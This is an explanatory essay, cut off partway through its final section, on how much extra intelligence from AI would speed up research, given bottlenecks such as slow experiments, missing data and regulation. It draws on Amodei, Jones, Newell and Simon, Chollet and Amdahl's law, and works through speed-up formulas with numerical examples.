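# Marginal returns to intelligence: which problems AI speeds up most, and which are held back by something else

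## What the marginal return to intelligence is

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra progress on a problem that comes from adding a little more thinking capacity while everything else stays the same. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which tries to estimate how much faster science, medicine and government would move if very capable AI existed. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds and sells AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the economist Benjamin Jones, turns the idea into a mathematical model of research.

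Economists have long spoken of marginal returns to labour, land and capital. The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds to the total output. Amodei takes the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. To use made-up numbers, suppose it has 100 single-seat planes and 60 pilots. Each new pilot up to the hundredth puts one more plane in the air. The next adds nothing, however gifted, because there is no plane left to fly. Pilots are still essential, since no plane can take off without one, but the marginal return to pilots has fallen to zero.

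Planes and pilots are complements, meaning each makes the other more useful. Whichever is in short supply is the bottleneck, the input that limits what the air force can do. In practice, bottlenecks are rarely absolute. An air force with spare pilots can fly its planes in shifts, so a few extra pilots would still help somewhat. Jones's model therefore includes a number for how strong the bottlenecks are.

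Thinking is like the pilots in this example. Its complements include data, laboratory time, equipment and legal permission, and where one of those is short, more thinking helps little. Jones, an economist, says that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, because calculation was only one of the things slowing economists down.

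Some delays occur because steps must be done in order, not because resources are scarce. For example, if a project needs five three-week rounds of cell culture, and the results of each round determine what to try in the next, these serial steps take fifteen weeks. More laboratories would not shorten that time, but a better scientist might, by learning enough from each round to need only three rounds.

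Thinking can be serial too. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) divides research into routine work that many agents can do in parallel, such as screening compounds, and insights that have to come in sequence. On this account, a country full of geniuses works best as a small team of thinkers directing an enormous staff. So "more intelligence" can mean three things that the air-force picture doesn't distinguish. More copies help with work that can be split up, faster thinking shortens the time between experiments, and better thinking can make some experiments unnecessary.

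### Powerful AI and two extreme forecasts

To ask what intelligence would add, one has to say how much of it is arriving. Amodei fixes the amount with a definition of what he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". By intelligence he means a general ability to solve problems, which takes in reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, and he leaves aside the dispute over whether that is really one ability. A powerful AI is a system with these properties:

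- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, programming and writing.
- It can do whatever a person can do from a computer, including using the internet, ordering materials, and giving or taking instructions.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, and it asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
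- It exists in millions of copies, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

His short version is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in a later essay about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In 2024 he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it clearly did not exist yet, and that his hunch was it would take another one to three years (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*).

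The definition covers only what the machines can do. Jones contrasts it with "transformative AI", which people define by its effect on the world, and which he takes to mean AI that makes progress ten times faster. A world could have the millions of geniuses without the tenfold acceleration if most research tasks turned out to need something a computer cannot supply.

Amodei rejects two forecasts about the effects of powerful AI. The first is that it would transform everything within days or even seconds, as each system designed a smarter successor until one solved every open problem in science and engineering. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments would still take time. The second is that powerful AI would change very little, because a shortage of data, or society itself, already limits the pace of progress. He attributes a version of this worry to the economist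 Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias, but doubts that either fully holds it.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* argues that social and economic hurdles may limit AI's impact even if the technology keeps improving. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, argues that the main obstacles in some of the largest sectors are regulatory, legal and social, and that better technology is not enough to remove them. It includes the story of someone who was once sure that online video would never work. He was wrong, but he would have been right to say that it would never do much for economic growth.

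Amodei counters this with a judgement and little evidence. He can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, on which a large group of very clever people would make drastically faster progress. He may well be right. But his middle position is consistent with a field moving slightly faster or ten times faster, and he says the answer varies by task. The framework can't be used to forecast progress until someone applies it to a particular problem.

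When Patel pressed him on this in 2026, he described the same "two poles" and placed his own view between them with the phrase "fast, but not infinitely fast". He gave the example of Claude Code, his company's programming tool. A single developer can start using it at once. A large company adopts it many months later, because its lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and then someone has to explain to the managers of 3,000 developers why they should switch.

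### Five things that limit intelligence

Amodei lists five factors that either limit intelligence or have to accompany it. He calls the list a guess.

The speed of the outside world limits how fast research can go. An experiment on cells or animals cannot finish before they have grown, and making hardware and waiting for people to answer also take time. When experiments must also be done one after another, a large project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

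A lack of data can also limit progress. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose among them. Amodei is unsure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are intrinsically hard to predict. The motion of three bodies under gravity can be chaotic, meaning tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Even a vast increase in computing power then extends the forecast only a little.

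Human constraints include legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behavior of governments. Supersonic flight and nuclear power work, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fear have greatly reduced their impact. He counts such constraints as real limits because an AI with decent aims would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster.

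Last come physical laws. Nothing outruns light, and erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy.

The five factors overlap. Amodei describes physical laws as a starker version of the first factor, and he says that in biology slow experiments, poor data and complexity are all tangled together. Equipment is the bottleneck in the air-force example, yet the list leaves out ordinary equipment and the money to buy it, except where it treats a missing accelerator as missing data. Jones does include them, since research in his model depends on microscopes, centrifuges, telescopes and buildings as well as on thought, and a more intelligent computer leaves most of those unchanged.

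The factors also differ in how long they limit progress. A biologist who needs an answer this year may have no alternative to experiments on live animals. Given longer, she or an AI might invent a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish. Physicists can eventually build a larger accelerator, and governments can reform the system of clinical trials. Amodei therefore separates short-run limits from long-run ones. That distinction is hard to dispute, but his expectation that most non-physical limits will loosen with time is contested. Because of the distinction, an estimate of marginal returns needs to specify a timescale, as Amodei's question does: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

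### Building intelligence, using it, and what the result is worth

Arguments about the effects of AI often mix up three questions: whether anyone can build more intelligence, whether more intelligence would help with a given problem, and whether solving that problem would matter much. Strictly speaking, the marginal return to intelligence concerns only the second question.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop in which AI systems help to develop better ones, and finds several shortages that could stall it. Human researchers could become scarce if AI can do only part of the research. Computing power could run short, for experiments or for training, and so could data, though some of the work the paper draws on implies that data will not be the obstacle. Amodei thinks the loop will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because each more capable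 system will run into the same slow experiments and missing data as the one before it.

The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures, according to the blog Noahpinion, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, rather than a tower taller, because past some point the ball is round enough. If he is right, there is a ceiling on how intelligent anything can usefully be, even with unlimited data and laboratories. Amodei's limits lie outside the mind, so one can accept either view and reject the other.

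How much intelligence helps with a problem depends a good deal on how broadly the problem is defined, so an estimate of the return to intelligence is ambiguous unless it names the goal. Jones deliberately leaves the goal open in his model. It can be one protein's structure, a drug for a particular cancer, or longer life for everybody. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, brought an enormous gain on the narrowest of those goals. In Jones's judgement, it has not sped up drug design very much on its own, because designing a drug involves many other tasks.

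The value of solving one problem also depends on progress on others. Jones points out that people depend on many organs, so a cure for one disease leaves them exposed to all the others, and greatly extending life would require progress against most diseases at once. He sees the same pattern in the economy, where slow sectors hold back overall growth more than fast ones raise it. He calls the combination a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks delay research in each field and slow fields then delay everything else.

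Talking with Patel, Amodei also wondered whether further gains in intelligence would matter much once human biology was solved. He said that harder mathematics problems would remain and that he did not think they would matter. Mathematicians may disagree, but the remark shows that a problem can respond very well to intelligence and still be worth little to most people. He also gave an example of the reverse, a very valuable solution that people have struggled to deliver. The world has had a polio vaccine for decades, but health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in the most remote places.

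### Where Amodei is confident and where he is not

*Machines of Loving Grace* later applies the framework to five areas, and the tone changes along the way. Amodei is bold about biology, where he expects fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten years. He expects the same in neuroscience, for the same reasons.

He says he is less confident about economic development. Inventing a technology has obviously high returns to intelligence, he writes, whereas an economy is complex and has many human constraints, such as corruption and distrust of treatments that work. He is somewhat sceptical that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could run an economy as well as prices do. Still, he thinks more intelligence would improve economic decisions, and cites the East Asian countries that grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late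 twentieth century. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world, which he says would not happen by default. For health, he guesses that perhaps half of the benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

On peace and government, Amodei sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI inherently favours democracy, because conflict has two sides and AI can help both. This is a different problem from a low marginal return. A government that wants better propaganda and the dissidents who want to defeat it may both gain a lot from more intelligence, but their gains may cancel out. None of the five limiting factors covers that case. Amodei also proposes using AI to make courts fairer and public services better, but warns that this may be unrealistically utopian. He makes almost no forecasts about work and meaning, and says that such questions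 tend to settle themselves over time.

This is partly a ranking of fields by their return to intelligence, since human constraints increase as the essay moves from biology to government. But Amodei's confidence also falls as he gets further from what he knows. He worked as a scientist in biology and neuroscience, and calls himself an informed amateur in development economics. The essay gives no way to separate the two effects, and a specialist in clinical trials or public administration might have judged the returns differently.

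His 2026 remarks to Patel keep roughly the same order. He worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them, and worried more that people in poor countries would not get the cures. He was also less sure when the revenue would arrive than when powerful AI would. He said powerful AI might be one or two years away, but the trillions in revenue could take another year or two to follow, or perhaps even five. Fortune (2026) reported that this uncertainty led Anthropic to spend more cautiously than the largest technology companies, since even a slight miscalculation could ruin it.

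## Intelligence as search, not a stock of facts

Amodei's definition of intelligence, a general ability to solve problems, does not explain why that ability should help more with one problem than with another. One explanation, much older than today's AI, is that solving a problem is a kind of search. The argument goes like this:

1. To solve a problem is to find something that works, such as a proof, a drug or a chess move, among a very large number of possibilities.
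2. Facts alone do not tell anyone where to look. A player can know every rule of chess and have no idea what to move next.
3. Intelligence is what makes the looking efficient, so that a solver needs fewer tries.
4. The return to intelligence therefore depends on whether the possibilities follow a pattern the solver can use, and on how long it takes to check each one.

### Generators and tests

Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), is the classic statement of this view. It describes a problem as a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Someone has a problem when she can test for a solution but her generator doesn't immediately produce one. In chess, checkmate is a simple test and anyone can generate legal moves, but nobody has a generator of winning moves. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems,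 follow the same scheme, proposing computer programs and scoring them automatically.

The number of possibilities makes this difficult. A chess player who considers 30 moves at each turn and looks six turns ahead has 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play to examine. If she considers only the three most promising moves each time, she has 3⁶, or 729. In 1975 some chess programs searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. A problem is hard when solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search.

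Knowing algebra can remove the trial and error from solving an equation. One could solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 15 by trying numbers until both sides match. A student who knows algebra instead subtracts 2x from both sides, subtracts 3, and divides by 3 to get x = 4. Each step removes one difference between the equation she has and the form she wants, so she never has to backtrack.

She can do this only because the problem has a structure. Newell and Simon point out that if solutions are scattered at random, no searcher can do better than any other except by luck. A genius trying combinations on a well-made lock needs as many attempts as anybody else. Intelligence helps only if the possibilities contain a pattern and the searcher can detect it and use it to change what she tries next.

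Sometimes a problem becomes much easier when it is described differently. Suppose you remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and want to know whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take practically for ever. But the missing corners are the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Newell and Simon concede that this may only move the search, from ways of placing dominoes to ways of describing the problem. Even so, an estimate of the return to intelligence may be too low if it assumes that problems will always be described as they are today.

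They were wrong to think it unlikely that a computer would play good chess by brute force. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining around 200 million positions a second. It had plenty of built-in chess knowledge but was far less selective than a grandmaster. A machine that checks positions this quickly can examine many bad moves and still find a good one.

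In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a program that looked up the best move for every chess position in a giant table would be very skilled but not at all intelligent. Newell and Simon had noticed a related weakness in the chess programs of their day, which rediscovered the same fact in position after position because they applied what they learned only in the position where they learned it. Such repetition is expensive in a laboratory, where rediscovering a fact can mean running another experiment.

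### One answer among 10,000

Suppose a chemist has 10,000 compounds, exactly one of which works, and a test that is always right. If she tests them in random order, she needs about 5,000 tests on average to find it. Now suppose a colleague who understands the chemistry can pick out 100 compounds that are certain to include the one that works, but can't narrow them down further. She now needs about 50 tests on average.

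| | Random order (about 5,000 tests) | Answer in the top 100 (about 50 tests) | Perfect guess (1 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test takes a minute | 3.5 days | 50 minutes | 1 minute |
| Each test takes three months, one after another | 1,250 years | 12.6 years | 3 months |

The ranking makes the search about a hundred times faster in both rows, but it saves far more time in the second because each test takes longer. With one-minute tests, the chemist could try all 10,000 compounds in a week, so a ranking that took her colleague two weeks would slow her down. With three-month tests, he could spend ten years on the ranking and still save her more than 1,200 years.

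Slow tests also limit the pace. After a hundredfold improvement, the chemist still waits 12.6 years. If her colleague can narrow the list to ten, she waits about 16 months. A perfect guess would save roughly another year, but no more than that, because she would still have to run one test to confirm it. Faster thinking would help her even less. If a computer produced the top-100 ranking in a second instead of a year, she would save one year out of nearly fourteen.

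So progress on a problem can be slow even when the return to better guessing is very high. Amodei's admirers and critics can both be right about drug development, for example, because the admirers are looking at how much a good guess saves and the critics at how long the remaining tests take.

A hundred laboratories could test the top 100 compounds at the same time and have the answer in three months, using 100 tests instead of 50 on average. That would be expensive, but without the ranking the chemist would need 10,000 laboratories, which is impractical. Testing in parallel also means she can't use one result to choose the next test. The example ignores this loss because it assumes that a failure tells her nothing about the other compounds.

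The example also assumes that the test is perfect. Suppose it wrongly passes 1 per cent of useless compounds. Testing all 10,000 then produces about 100 false successes alongside the real one, while testing only the top 100 produces about one false success. Good guesses help much less if the test measures the wrong thing, because a skilful search will then find compounds that pass the test whether or not they work.

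### Science as a search over combinations

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl have built models of AI in science on this idea. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes an innovator who has a prediction of how likely each candidate is to succeed. She tests the most promising candidates first and stops when one works or when the next is not worth the cost of testing. If success is worth $1 million and a test costs $10,000, she should test candidates with at least a 1 per cent chance of success until one works.

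In the model, AI predicts better than theory or intuition. Better predictions can either reduce or increase the number of tests worth running. Suppose an old theory gives each of 200 compounds a 1 per cent chance of success. AI might raise 20 of them to 8 per cent and push the rest below the threshold for testing, so that the innovator runs at most 20 tests. Or it might give a 2 per cent chance to each of 300 compounds that everybody had written off, leaving her with more compounds worth testing than before and making laboratory time scarcer. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not arrive without significant investment in testing capacity.

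They also compare testing in sequence with testing in parallel. Faster tests help the sequential tester most, since she waits for every one of them. If the chemist with 50 three-month tests could halve the length of each, she would save more than six years. A hundred laboratories testing in parallel would save six weeks. If the model is right, science could settle into running either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence, and governments might do a lot of good by moving it towards the second. One way to run fast tests in sequence is the "self-driving lab", in which an AI proposes an experiment, a robot runs it, and the result improves the next proposal. The Canadian government made a very large grant for such laboratories in 2023.

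Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend the idea from testing candidates to research as a whole. They divide research into four stages and multiply them together:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here ω is scientific productivity. The other letters stand for how often a team comes up with a question (α), how readily it finds an idea for answering that question (β), how likely a proposed design is to pass its test (γ), and how many tests a scientist can run in a given time (δ). In the running example, the question is how to treat a disease caused by a faulty protein, the idea is a family of molecules that might bind to the protein, the design is one of those molecules, and the test is whether it binds.

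For the design stage, the expected number of tests is 1/γ. Guessing at random among 10,000 compounds takes 10,000 tests on average, and guessing within the right 100 takes 100. Both figures are double the chemist's because the formula keeps the chance of success constant, while hers rises as she crosses off failures. The gain is a hundredfold in both cases.

The search space is far larger at the idea stage, where thirty existing ideas can combine in more than a billion ways. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team can consider only about 0.7 combinations for each existing idea, or 21 in total. They choose 0.7 to make the mathematics fit a standard model of economic growth, and they admit that the assumptions behind it are strong. The example still shows how much depends on picking the right 21.

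Because the model multiplies the stages, doubling γ doubles productivity no matter how slow the tests are. Slow tests don't limit this gain because the model always gives the team enough scientists to run all the tests it needs. Better designs then let a smaller team do the same work, which raises output per scientist but doesn't necessarily finish the work any sooner. Predicting when a cure will arrive therefore requires a different model.

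### Why the returns should differ by field

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, names three conditions that make a scientific problem suitable for AI. There must be too many possibilities to try one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough data, real or simulated, to train a model. These are close to Newell and Simon's conditions, with the data supplying the detectable pattern. Hassabis thinks many problems meet his three conditions.

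Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, an earlier draft of the same work, use the four stages to compare fields:

- **Biology and medicine** have vast numbers of possibilities and plenty of data. AlphaFold is the main example. With the right investments in data and in understanding what the models do, they think AI could perhaps double scientific productivity here.
- **Materials science** has more than 10⁶⁰ possible compounds, and AI can suggest ones with the properties a researcher wants. Somebody still has to make each compound and measure it, which is costly.
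- **Physics** benefits where experiments produce huge datasets that need sifting for patterns and anomalies. AI helps less in theoretical physics, where progress may depend on a new analogy.
- **Mathematics** has AI systems that can produce proofs a computer can verify. Choosing which questions are worth asking is partly a matter of taste.
- **Social science** often has sparse data in which cause and effect are hard to separate, and its questions involve ethical choices.

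This is informed guesswork. The model doesn't produce the doubling in biology, which is far below the roughly tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects. The draft also strangely groups mathematics with the social sciences as a field that relies heavily on human judgement. Yet mathematics has an endless supply of possible proofs, an exact measure of success and results that are easy to check, so by the search argument it should be near the top of the list.

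Agrawal and colleagues assume people will keep an advantage in judgement, meaning the ability to see what matters in a situation, for perhaps ten years. They base part of their case on ARC, a set of puzzles that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Early in 2024 the best general models scored about 9 per cent. By the end of that year a specialised system had reached 87.5 per cent. By January 2026 the best systems had reached 54.2 per cent on a harder version, where scores had started in the low single digits the year before. Despite these gains, Agrawal and colleagues expect a gap to persist across the wide range of things that people judge well.

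A good score on grid puzzles doesn't show that a machine has the scientific judgement to choose a research question. But the gap has been closing so quickly that it would be unwise to base a ten-year forecast on it.

### How much of the work does knowledge do?

The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in the late 1980s that expert performance comes mostly from knowing a great many specific things. They saw search as a fallback for when knowledge runs out. A doctor who has seen a rare disease before may recognise it in a minute, while one who has never heard of it may be unable to diagnose it by reasoning.

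The evidence from chess supports them, and it comes from Newell and Simon themselves. A master's skill depends largely on a store of about 50,000 patterns, each linked to a suggested action, so recognising a pattern replaces search. Newell and Simon also thought that any machine able to match human experts would probably need a very large store of knowledge. One of the few programs they counted as performing at a professional level was DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum helped to build and which used chemists' rules to work out the structure of molecules.

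This means step 2 of the argument is too strong, because some facts also guide search. "In positions like this, attack the king's side" is both a fact about chess and a guide to search, and there may be no clean line between the two. A narrower claim still holds, which is that stored knowledge helps a solver get quickly through problems that people have already solved, while research is mostly about the ones they haven't. Knowing the textbook rules out a lot of bad guesses about an open problem, but no textbook contains the answer.

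The history of AI since then has counted against the idea that people should write knowledge into a machine by hand, as Lenat had people do with common-sense facts for decades. In his essay on the "bitter lesson", which Agrawal and colleagues discuss, the AI researcher Richard Sutton says that researchers have repeatedly tried to build in human knowledge, but that search and learning, which are general methods that use more computing power, have worked better in the long run. But today's language models also contain an enormous amount of knowledge, which they learned from text. Sutton seems to be right about how to get knowledge into a machine, and Lenat and Feigenbaum right that a capable machine needs a lot of it.

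### Knowledge that is in no database

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy runs on belongs to particular people in particular places. A foreman knows which machine is unreliable, and a shopkeeper knows which supplier is late this week. Hayek doubted that any central planner could collect all this, let alone in time to use it. Similarly, an AI in a data centre can't deduce that a warehouse roof started leaking this morning, however well it reasons.

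Some of this knowledge is hard to collect because the people who have it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge. On his blog, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, no one at Zeiss knows how the company does it, because hundreds of small tricks are spread across its workforce and many people don't notice the ones they use.

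Smith thinks AI could acquire this kind of tacit knowledge. A firm that wanted to catch up could give its workers smart glasses and gloves, put sensors all over the plant, and have AI suggest small changes to the process. Many of the changes would fail, but some would work, and the firm could start the next round at once. Agrawal and colleagues offer some support for this in principle. They think tacit knowledge helps explain why older, rule-based AI disappointed, and that a system that learns from examples might pick up what nobody can write down.

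The proposal is plausible, but Smith gives no example of a company that has done it. Workers would have to agree to the recording, and the plant would have to test each change on real equipment. He also says that the gain would come from processing a lot of data quickly, not from raw intelligence. So his reply mostly confirms Hayek's point here. More thinking can't make up for missing information. Someone has to collect it, and sensors complement intelligence in doing so, as laboratories do.

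### Is there a ceiling?

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that can only get so round because he thinks of it as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. The ratio measures how well a mind turns information into something useful. In the chemist's case, if the available evidence narrows the field to 100 compounds and no further, the best possible reasoner still needs about 50 tests. A colleague who has already found those 100 has reached the bound, and replacing him with a superintelligence would gain nothing until new evidence came in.

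Chollet thinks individual people are just short of the bound. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he grants that machines will also think faster and have unlimited memory with perfect recall, but he says people can get most of this from external tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about particular tasks. They predict AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because the outcome is partly random and good forecasters are already near the limit.

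Smith accepts that there may be such a limit, and he suggested something like it himself a year earlier. One of his replies is that machines can be copied, so building more data centres produces more thinking, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. That is true and important, but Chollet can agree with it, because a hundred copies of the best possible reasoner would rank the 10,000 compounds no better than one would. The copies could, however, work on a hundred different problems at once.

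Smith's idea of "cloud laws" challenges Chollet's view more directly. Cloud laws are real, usable regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules to explain how people communicate, with little success. Language models then learned to write fluently without anyone being able to say how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might follow cloud laws too. If they do, groups of people with ordinary computers have been leaving a lot of information unused, and Chollet overestimates how close they can come to what AI can do.

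Language is one good example, and Smith presents the rest as speculation, but the distance to the ceiling clearly varies. People turned out to be far below it at chess, and Smith suspects they are close to it when deciding where to have lunch. For most scientific problems, nobody knows how much people could still learn from the existing data. A better reasoner could find the one compound that works without new tests if the records on those 10,000 compounds contain a pattern that distinguishes it; otherwise the chemist will have to run more tests.

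## How to calculate the speed-up when only some steps get faster

When only one step of a project gets faster, the other steps limit how soon the project can finish. You can calculate that limit with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than many people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. The same calculation works for a drug programme or a building site.

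### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 12 years. The researchers spend 4 of those years thinking and 8 waiting for cells to grow, patients to respond and regulators to reply. An AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the 4 years to about five months. The waiting still takes 8 years, so the project lasts 8.4 years, a speed-up of 1.43. If the AI thinks a hundred times as fast, the project lasts 8.04 years and the speed-up is 1.49. Even if thinking took no time, the project would last 8 years, so the speed-up cannot exceed 12/8, or 1.5.

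To put this in symbols, call the original time 1. Let p be the fraction of it that goes on the step that improves, and let k be the number of times faster that step becomes. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p, and the improved step takes p/k. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). In the example p is 1/3, so the limit is 1.5. For a tenfold speed-up, thinking would have to take up at least 90 per cent of the project's time, and at exactly 90 per cent it would have to become instantaneous.

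Once thinking is fast, making it faster saves little time. After the tenfold improvement, thinking takes up less than 5 per cent of the 8.4 years the project now takes. Doubling its speed again would save about ten weeks, while halving the waiting would save four years. Halving the waiting in the original project, without AI, would have shortened it to 8 years.

The rule extends to any number of steps. The new total time is the sum of each step's original time divided by its own speed-up. Suppose the 8 years of waiting consist of 3 in the laboratory and 5 in clinical trials, and robots double the speed of the laboratory work while AI makes thinking ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 1.5 + 5 = 6.9 years instead of 12, a speed-up of 1.7. This overall figure is a weighted harmonic mean of the steps' speed-ups, an average in which the smallest speed-ups count most.

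Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the waiting stays the same. If researchers already plan the next experiment while the current one is running, faster planning saves less time than the formula gives. But better thinking may remove some of the waiting. If the 8 years of waiting consist of four two-year experiments, and a cleverer design makes one unnecessary, the waiting falls to 6 years and the limit on the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 2.

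### Research as an average of many tasks

A whole field of research is harder to describe than one project, because spending across the field can shift when one step gets faster. Jones's model allows for this. Jones released it as a working paper in 2025, and it is due to appear in the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

In the model, research consists of many tasks. For a cancer drug, they include identifying a mutation, working out what the affected protein does, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. For an economist who uses American government data, they include getting approval from the Census Bureau and learning how its databases work. Researchers spend money on each task to produce some output, and the rate of progress depends on an average of those outputs.

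The bottleneck parameter, theta (θ), determines what kind of average it is. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them becomes 100 times as productive:

| Theta | Type of average | Progress after the hundredfold gain | Limit if that task keeps improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | None |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | None |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
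| Towards minus infinity | The lowest value | 1 | 1 |

Jones assumes that theta is below zero, so improvements that leave some tasks unchanged can increase progress only up to a limit. If the output of any one task is zero, progress is zero.

In the model, either a person or a machine can do a task, and "machine" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines do. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if that costs no more than paying a person to do the same work. Suppose a technician costs $50 an hour and runs ten tests in that time, while a robot costs $20 an hour and runs eight. The robot is slower, but its tests cost $2.50 each rather than $5, so the laboratory uses the robot. Machine productivity is an average of how good machines are at the tasks they do.

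Finally, the laboratory has a fixed budget, which it divides among the tasks so as to make as much progress as possible.

### Better machines doing the same tasks

In this model, the marginal return to machine intelligence equals the share of the research budget spent on machines. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and international figures, so Jones takes the machine share to be about one-third. Making machines 1 per cent more productive then speeds up progress by about 0.33 per cent.

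This return falls as the machines improve. They need less and less of the budget, and the work that people do increasingly sets the pace. To estimate the effect of a large improvement one therefore needs a different formula. If machine productivity rises by a factor of λ, and s is the machine share of spending beforehand, then

speed-up = (1 − s(1 − λ^(−b)))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With theta at −1, b is 1/2. For a hundredfold improvement, λ^(−b) is 1/10, so with s at 1/3 the expression in the outer brackets is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. Raising 0.7 to the power −2 gives a speed-up of 2.04. A tenfold improvement gives 1.68. As λ grows without limit, λ^(−b) disappears and the formula becomes

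limit = (1 − s)^(−1/b) = (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

So infinitely productive machines would make research a little more than twice as fast.

The calculation assumes that machines improve only at the tasks they already do, and that people keep doing all the work they do now, including most of the thinking. It describes laboratories with perfect instruments and computers but the same scientists, so it isn't a forecast for Amodei's "country of geniuses."

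It also assumes that ordinary equipment improves as much as AI does. Jones therefore works out a case in which AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half do not improve. The share s in the formula for the limit falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and the speed-up falls from 2.25 to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

Even a 1.44-fold speed-up would matter a great deal if it applied to economic growth. It would raise productivity growth from 1.8 per cent a year, about the rate since the Industrial Revolution, to 2.6 per cent. After 150 years people would be about 50 times as rich as they are today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. Jones suggests the term "economically meaningful AI" for gains of this size, which are far below the tenfold acceleration he requires for transformative AI.

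### Why saved money helps more than saved time

When a third of the budget becomes free in the model, the speed-up can reach 2.25, compared with at most 1.5 when a third of the time became free in the 12-year project. The model's speed-up can be higher because a laboratory can move money from one task to another.

Suppose a laboratory spends $12 million a year, $4 million on machines and $8 million on people, and theta is −1. Its machines then become infinitely productive, so machine tasks no longer limit progress. If the laboratory kept paying for the same amount of human work, it would make progress 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. But it can now move the $4 million it spent on machines to people, which gets 1.5 times as much human work done. Together, the two gains make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast. The team on the 12-year project cannot get the second gain, because the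 years it saves on thinking do not make cells grow faster.

The size of the gain also depends on theta. With the same budget, the limit is about 3.4 if theta is −0.5 and 1.8 if theta is −2. It approaches 1.5 as theta falls toward minus infinity. At that extreme, progress equals the output of the worst task, so better machines help only if the laboratory reallocates the $4 million. The limit then matches Amdahl's figure because a complete set of tasks costs a third less, just as the 12-year project takes a third less time.

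Which of the two calculations to use depends on whether more money can speed up the slow step. If a clinical trial is slow because one hospital sees few suitable patients, paying for more hospitals may speed it up. But money can't do much to shorten a trial that is slow because doctors must follow each patient for five years.

There are two further reasons to be careful with the higher figure. Jones measures progress per dollar, and a laboratory with more staff may run more projects without finishing any of them sooner. He also assumes that research hiring doesn't change wages, because research makes up only about 3 per cent of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every laboratory tried to hire more cell biologists at once, their pay would rise and the same budget would buy less of their work.

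### When AI takes over the researchers' tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. Let h be the share of today's human tasks that people would still do. If machines are infinitely productive, the limit becomes

limit = (h(1 − s))^(−1/b)

If AI takes over 25 per cent of human tasks, h is 0.75. With theta at −1 and s at 1/3, the limit is then (0.75 × 2/3)^(−2), which is 4. If AI takes over 90 per cent of human tasks, the limit is 225.

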